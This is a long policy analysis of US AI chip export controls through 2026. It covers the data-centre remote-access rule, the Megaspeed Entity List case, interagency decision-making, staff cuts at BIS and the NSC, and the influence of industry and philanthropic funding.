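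- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions."
- **Five countries.** Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely places for diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files reports.
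- **Recommender systems.** The data-centre requirement does not apply to the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.
- **Chip factories.** Chip designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips have fewer ways to show a foundry or packaging company that their design falls outside the controls.

"Significant" computing power means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 or H200 scores 15,832, so:

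12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

About 215 of Nvidia's best 2025 chips would reach the same limit. On 758 H100s, the training run for DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and modest models, but not enough to keep up with the largest American developers.

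The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that an operator has linked to work as one. It therefore restricts training better than it restricts the use of finished models. A large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but a company can run copies of a trained model in many separate places, each below the limit. The recommender exemption may be another weak point, because the same chips can switch between recommending videos and training a language model, and BIS would mostly have to rely on the data centre's operator to tell it how they are being used.

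Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the past "contestable", namely those on the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese customers remotely. Operators can argue that they relied on what BIS had told the industry since 2009.

#### What Commerce still decides

The Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, but they had to leave Commerce to run it. Lutnick can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Rubio holds both jobs, but Lutnick does not need his agreement. The rule also mentions penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, but does not specify what would trigger them. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, stressed how much discretion Lutnick had over which buyers would face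 more safeguards.

Case-by-case review gives officials the most discretion. BIS presumes that it will refuse a Chinese company's application to import a Blackwell chip, but officials can judge an application to rent thousands of them in Malaysia on its merits. The rule could therefore block almost all such rentals or allow almost all of them with little scrutiny.

The rule changes what happens when Commerce delays. Before it took effect on 19 November, chips could keep going to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia for as long as Lutnick did nothing. Now many of those shipments have to wait for a licence from BIS, which was already slow to approve them.

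The new rule formally repeals Joe Biden's diffusion rule but restricts sales to five countries that Biden's rule had also limited. It is much narrower, since it has no national allowances and doesn't apply to most countries. Both administrations, however, worried about chips passing through third countries.

### The trade war warning and the trip to China

Lutnick had grounds for his warning, because a new restriction might have led China to cut off rare earth exports again, as it did during the 2025 tariff fight.

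His colleagues' reply is stronger for the action against Megaspeed than for the limit on remote access. Washington can hardly enforce export controls if it will not act on suspected smuggling for fear of Beijing's reaction, and acting against Megaspeed took nothing from Chinese companies that they were entitled to. The remote-access limit, however, ended a practice that had been lawful for Chinese companies for years, so Beijing could reasonably treat it as a new restriction.

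BIS released the rule the week Trump was due to visit China. Officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The timing made it harder for Trump to present the visit as a sign of improving relations, but it also gave him something to bargain with. The interim rule was open for comment until 19 January 2027, and officials could soften its effect by granting licences, without amending it.

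Bessent had openly treated the H20 restriction as something to bargain with, so Beijing had reason to see this rule the same way. But Trump does not appear to have traded it that week, and the rule took effect on 19 November as planned. The next day Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, which suggests he objected to unlicensed supplies and not to the H200 sales.

### The Entity List and Congress

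The November rule did not name Megaspeed, but Commerce added the company to the Entity List on 23 November, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The listing came 18 days after the Oval Office meeting and covered seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which now need a licence for every item subject to American export rules. BIS will presume that applications should be refused. Officials cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not say that any diversion had taken place.

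One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues, according to Bot Mutiny. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating Megaspeed and did not want companies to use the country as a "conduit" around American controls.

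Commerce did not need proof of a crime to act against Megaspeed, as the Jinhua case had shown. Defenders of the delay could argue that Commerce should not have acted publicly during a criminal investigation, but the company had known since June 2025 that investigators were interested in it, because they had questioned its chief executive. State, Defense and Energy can formally outvote Commerce in the committee that adds names to the list, although Commerce still has to publish the result.

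The listing had less effect than it would have had earlier, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before and the November rule already required a licence for AI chips going to a Singaporean company in any of the three countries. Chris McGuire, who helped plan the 2022 controls, went further, saying the listing "has ZERO effect!" because Commerce had left out a key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). That seems too strong for the listing as a whole, since it covers much more than AI chips and sets a stricter standard for licences.

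Jensen Huang's return did not reverse any of this. CNBC reported on 24 November, the day after the listing, that he was coming back to lead Nvidia. According to headlines in 黃's outlet, Trump had already said he had no objection and would not replace Lutnick.

In Congress, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington state, challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed (EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked for records to find out whether officials had mishandled the investigation. Kessler's July testimony to Congress about H200s in China does not settle this, because it described exports that Washington had approved, while the Megaspeed case concerns chips that may have gone without approval.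 Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that chips were being smuggled, but this did not establish what Megaspeed had done.

The defence bill before Congress in early December would write limits on remote use into law. In the meantime, data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence from BIS.

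## Who has worked on the technical detail

By November 2026 the Treasury and the NSC staff were writing chip rules for the Commerce Department to publish. Twelve years earlier, Commerce's own specialists had refused Intel permission for a sale to China. The table compares the main cases in between.

| Case | Highest level reached | Stated reason | Source of technical detail | Interagency review |
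|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and Tianhe, 2014–15 | Interagency committee | Nuclear weapons research | Specialists in Commerce, Defense, State and Energy | Yes |
| Aixtron and Lattice, 2016–17 | President | Military uses, Chinese state money | Departments on the foreign investment committee | Yes |
| ZTE, 2018 | President | Broken sanctions, then a trade deal | Sanctions investigators | None known before Trump's reversal |
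| Huawei, 2019–20 | President | Iran sanctions | Commerce staff | Yes |
| CHIPS Act, 2021–22 | President and Congress | Shortages, dependence on Taiwan | Commerce analysts, chip companies | Joint briefings, then a vote |
| First AI chip controls, 2022 | President | Chinese military modernisation, human rights | NSC staff from think tanks, with BIS | Yes |
| Revised limits and country allowances, 2023–25 | White House | Gaps in the first rule, diversion | BIS, industry engineers, NSC and Defense staff | Yes |
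| H20 and H200, 2025–26 | President | Supercomputing risk, then trade and Chinese dependence | Nvidia, David Sacks, BIS | None made public |
| Two Claude models, June 2026 | Commerce secretary | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Amazon's researchers | None |
| Megaspeed and remote access, 2026 | President | Diversion of chips | Intelligence agencies, Treasury, NSC staff | Yes, among cabinet secretaries |

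Presidents dealt with chips well before anyone gave AI as the reason. They decided the Aixtron and Lattice cases because only a president can prohibit a takeover, and Trump took up ZTE because it mattered to Xi. The last two columns of the table changed more. In most of the cases before 2025, several departments reviewed the decision, and officials with no commercial interest in it supplied much of the technical detail. In the H200 and Claude cases, companies that had such an interest supplied much of it.

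The stated reasons are a weaker guide, because officials tend to choose reasons their audience already understands. Tarun Chhabra, who led the technology directorate under Biden, told ChinaTalk that in 2022 the easiest reason to explain was that the chips went into computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design. He added that this was true, but not at the scale export controls would really affect.

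### How each group gained access

Officials consulted licensing engineers because the rules required it. Each department has to answer by a deadline, so an Energy Department specialist could object to a supercomputer sale without knowing anyone in the White House. But the rules required opinions only on one application at a time, and few senior officials cared about the subject. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 1* (2024) dates the revival of interest among defence officials to 2016 and among politicians to the shortages of 2020.

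The think-tank researchers took jobs on the NSC staff, where they could call the meetings themselves. Chhabra said it was hard to find people who understood the technology and could also work in government. He thought the post mattered as much as the person, because trade officials and diplomats would always be in the meetings, but nobody might argue for technological competition with China unless it was their whole job.

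Technology investors joined the Trump administration in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host who had raised money for Trump's campaign, became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior policy adviser on AI. Both knew the companies and their products well, but neither had worked on export controls. Krishnan helped with the administration's plan for a national framework on AI regulation, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

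Dean Ball, who worked alongside them at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) until August 2025, gave the fullest account of how people were invited to policy meetings, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. An office gets invited if it has a stake in the issue, which Washington calls "equities", but AI touches almost everything, so nearly every office can claim one. Ball found that job titles mattered little below the most senior rank. People invited whoever they thought would say something useful, and they needed that input immediately because the chief of staff was rarely thinking more than ten days ahead.

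Ball got into these conversations by visiting agencies and by drafting the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. Whoever "holds the pen", as he put it, decides between agencies when their comments conflict. He used AI to predict the agencies' objections. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, so the plan went through 20 to 40 small reviews in parallel, and agencies saw the whole text only at the last minute. This process was quick and made leaks less likely, but engineers in one department had little chance to notice mistakes in passages meant for another.

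A White House that works like this favors people with a clear argument and access, and Jensen Huang had both. Under Biden, Nvidia's lobbying had mostly failed. Five people told The Wire China that the company's representatives dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed in private meetings. A former senior Commerce official thought Nvidia might have had more say over where the limit was set if it had not opposed having one at all. The American makers of chipmaking equipment were more cooperative. They persuaded many officials that narrowly targeted rules would work, and kept much of their Chinese business.

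Huang did better once he could talk to the president directly. Two analysts noticed that Trump's description of the H20 as old and obsolete closely matched what Nvidia said in private. Caputo and Curi judged that Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China weaker chips was good for national security.

By mid-2026 cabinet secretaries and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had taken over much of the work. Sacks had moved to the president's council of outside science advisers, and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how influence passed to Wiles, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour until the order on Anthropic's models made him useful again. Amazon took its concerns about those models to Bessent, although the Treasury does not oversee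 AI testing. Banks and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him, and he had convinced Wiles that Anthropic's Mythos model could threaten the financial system.

They gained access through rank and the president's trust, and they needed other people to explain the technology to them.

### What the government lost in 2025

In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. Trump had appointed him only months earlier. The administration later closed Feith's directorate and replaced it with a team on supply chain security. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told The Wire China.

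Some of the directorate's work continued elsewhere. After Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the NSC staff in late May, Ball said, anything vaguely related to AI passed to him by default. Ball left in August. He thought the change strengthened OSTP inside the White House but weakened it against the departments, because a cabinet secretary can resist a small science office more easily than that office and the NSC together.

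In July the State Department closed its Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. It fired career officials and reassigned diplomats. A former State official said even the political appointees were "apoplectic". By contrast, Chhabra said, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia had been building up their ability to coordinate technology and security policy, and some governments had asked the Biden administration for advice on setting up such offices.

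BIS lost at least 30 per cent of its export control policy and licensing staff through resignations and cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led. Tens of thousands of licence applications piled up. Officials outside BIS drafted the 2025 controls on chip-design software without involving its staff. Three people told The Wire China that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had limited access to Lutnick.

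This became a bigger problem in 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Kessler heard repeated warnings about Megaspeed at meetings of deputy secretaries and answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." The deputies could not settle the matter because Commerce's representative would not decide. Curi and Caputo also found that, by 11 November, Commerce had not added a company to the Entity List in more than a year.

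At the same time, the administration proposed to increase BIS's funding by 59 per cent. Before the 2024 election, the agency had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, so the increase would bring its budget to roughly $300 million. The two policies are compatible if the administration wanted more enforcement by new people. But it takes years to learn how a chip designer might get around a rule, and the staff with that knowledge left before the new funding could arrive.

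### The case for a smaller staff

The State Department replied that its reorganisation had "streamlined decision-making" and removed duplication without harming core capabilities. Ball made a similar argument about OSTP. He had heard that it had about 150 people under Biden. It had 25 or 30 when he left, and he thought the smaller staff had done considerably more. He said that a biosecurity team of ten and a biotechnology team of ten would spend much of their time fighting over which subject belonged to whom.

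He also defended the idea behind the cuts. Trump prefers to govern through cabinet members he knows, and the NSC staff had become too large for any president to know personally. On this view, Commerce should write chip rules rather than White House staff. This makes responsibility clearer, since voters and Congress can blame a secretary more easily than an NSC director they have never heard of.

Ball was also right that formal review does not guarantee informed decisions. He described career officials sending him a recommendation without any of the background and giving him two hours to approve it.

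But the model depends on the secretary. Ball acknowledged that a micromanager could turn it into a series of bottlenecks, with each deputy copying the boss, when an interviewer asked about reports that Lutnick was personally approving every Commerce contract above $100,000, including bulk orders of office supplies. The backlog of export licences looks like the same problem. In November 2026 the administration also abandoned Ball's division of labour when the Treasury and the NSC wrote Commerce's rule on remote access.

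A small staff may also be better at writing a strategy than at carrying it out. Ball left partly because he thought that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas and that others would be better at making agencies carry out the plan. He thought there was a reasonable case for selling China some chips, but said doing so required a framework that set how much better than the best Chinese chip the product could be and how many China could buy. When Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip, Saif Khan and the RAND researcher Lennart Heim, both outside the government by then, explained publicly what that would mean.

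### What came back in 2026

The government regained some technical capacity in 2026, mostly for testing AI models. Chris Fall, who ran the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, held technical meetings with companies during the dispute over Anthropic's models. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The arrangement may bring technical advice closer to the president but may also make it harder for the testers to report findings the White House dislikes.

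In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the task force's members. They were to report to Trump and Wiles. The task force coordinates agencies and talks to companies and the public, which is different from working out a performance limit. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible part in it.

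The new arrangement soon lost people too. Wiles had coordinated AI policy among the departments for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, but by late November Stephen Miller was chief of staff. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left in November. He had clashed with Bessent over the response to Anthropic's models, and his head of policy had been planning to leave since June. Miller reportedly argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

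His chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer, so the White House seemed to want more technical knowledge in the post. But Davies needed Senate confirmation, and in the meantime the White House gave the office to Clayton, on top of his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

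The November rule is the best evidence that chip expertise had returned. Someone at the Treasury or the NSC understood total processing performance well enough to set a limit for whole data centres. The administration has not said who, or whether the supply chain team that replaced Chhabra's old directorate took part.

### Counting attention and capacity

OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying disclosures, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The sharp rise came after ChatGPT's release and the first chip controls, so it did not cause those controls. A university asking for a research grant counts the same as Nvidia asking for an export licence. The totals also include organisations that had lobbied for years and only recently began listing AI on their disclosure forms.

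Nvidia reported about $640,000 of federal lobbying in 2024, very little for a company its size, and several times as much in 2025. These figures barely reflect the most important part of its influence, Huang's meetings with the president, which cost almost nothing and came shortly before the decisions that mattered most to the company. Lobbying figures also exclude the money Nvidia's opponents spend on research and fellowships, because publishing a paper doesn't count as lobbying.

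Stanford University's AI Index counted 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Only one of the 2023 bills became law. These counts show that members want to be seen acting on AI, but not whether they understand it. The counts can also miss the most consequential measures when negotiators attach them to bills on other subjects, as they did with the three chip measures in the 2026 defence bill.

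Staff per licence application comes closer to measuring capacity. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, or at least 25,000 in a year of 250 working days. With fewer than 600 employees before the cuts, that was more than 40 applications for each person, including criminal investigators and office staff who never see one. If 30 per cent of the licensing staff leave and the number of applications stays the same, the load on each person who remains rises by about 43 per cent:

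1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43

The ratio doesn't measure how hard the applications are. A request to ship a common machine tool to Canada may take minutes, while an H200 order for a Chinese cloud company requires someone to judge who will really use the chips. It also doesn't measure delays in senior review. If Kessler reviews nearly every licence himself, hiring more officers may only lengthen the queue of applications awaiting his review.

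CSIS suggested that these measures leave out another kind of capacity, help from American intelligence agencies. During the Cold War, the agencies helped enforce export controls and got solid results, but they later neglected the work. Ball, who disagreed with much of Biden's policy, also thought they could share far more information with BIS.

### Philanthropic money and industry money

Critics have objected that a few donors chose the experts Washington heard from. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded CSET, supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays specialists to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies for a year or two. Politico drew attention to these fellowships in October 2023. Many members of Congress have nobody on their staff who knows the subject, so a free expert can have a lot of influence. The critics also said the network worried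 more about future catastrophes than about harms AI was already doing, and that it had ties to leading AI companies, including Anthropic.

Horizon denied having a policy agenda. Its defenders add that an office can turn a fellow down, and that without fellows, offices would often get their information from lobbyists. CSET's defenders can make a similar argument, since few others in AI policy then knew the chip industry.

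CSET's researchers had published their own policy proposal and advised against banning AI chip exports for the time being. Biden's officials banned those exports, which suggests that the money did not buy the policy.

The complaint that the researchers shared a single school of thought is more convincing. They belonged to one small circle and failed to anticipate the same two problems, chip smuggling and a president willing to trade the controls away. Someone who had worked on the ZTE case might have raised both. A donor who wants better policy could reasonably fund more researchers who disagree with one another.

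Industry advisers deserve the same scrutiny. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had granted him ethics waivers. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks officials' ties to business, profiled him that August in its series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He took the job ten months after leaving government, so it is weak evidence about why he wrote the Action Plan as he did. Chhabra also went from government to an AI company, Anthropic, which favours strict chip controls and competes with Chinese developers.

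Industry advisers did not all want the same thing either. The Action Plan kept the existing controls and called for new ones on components for chipmaking equipment, which Nvidia's critics could support. Still, a financial stake should count for more than a shared outlook, because Nvidia earns money on every chip the government lets it sell, while Open Philanthropy earned nothing from the ban. But donors' convictions are harder to detect, since disclosure rules cover money and not beliefs.

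### Did expertise rise or leave?

One explanation for the change since 2015 is that, as AI became more important, the people who understood chips moved from licensing offices to the White House, and decisions moved with them. This explanation fits 2021 to 2024 fairly well. The NSC staff who called the meetings could work out what a performance limit would do, and when Commerce proposed a weak limit in 2023, other officials knew enough to object.

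That explanation does not fit 2025, when decisions stayed with the president and a few senior officials while much of the staff who had prepared those decisions left. A better explanation is that attention rose while expertise left. This also accounts for some of the mistakes, such as the order on Anthropic's models, which in practice also cut off the company's American users.

Still, the departures explain less than the former officials suggest. Many of those officials lost their jobs or saw their policies overturned, so they have reason to think the lack of experts was decisive. Trump overrode his law enforcement and intelligence advisers on ZTE in 2018, when the NSC still had its specialists. He approved the H200 sales for reasons he stated openly, and a better-staffed NSC might have argued against them more carefully without changing his mind. Sacks and Lutnick also disagreed about whether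 China could make enough chips to export, which is a basic factual question. Even if a good staff had given the president an agreed estimate, he could still have chosen a trade deal over security.

The cuts probably did more damage to the work that presidents never see, such as checking an exporter's claims, noticing that a Malaysian data centre has ordered far more chips than its customers could use, and rewriting a limit when a product gets around it. In 2014 officials already got most of their technical information from companies, but specialists in four departments could question it. By 2026 officials relied on Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI for much of what they knew about the new models and had fewer specialists to question it.
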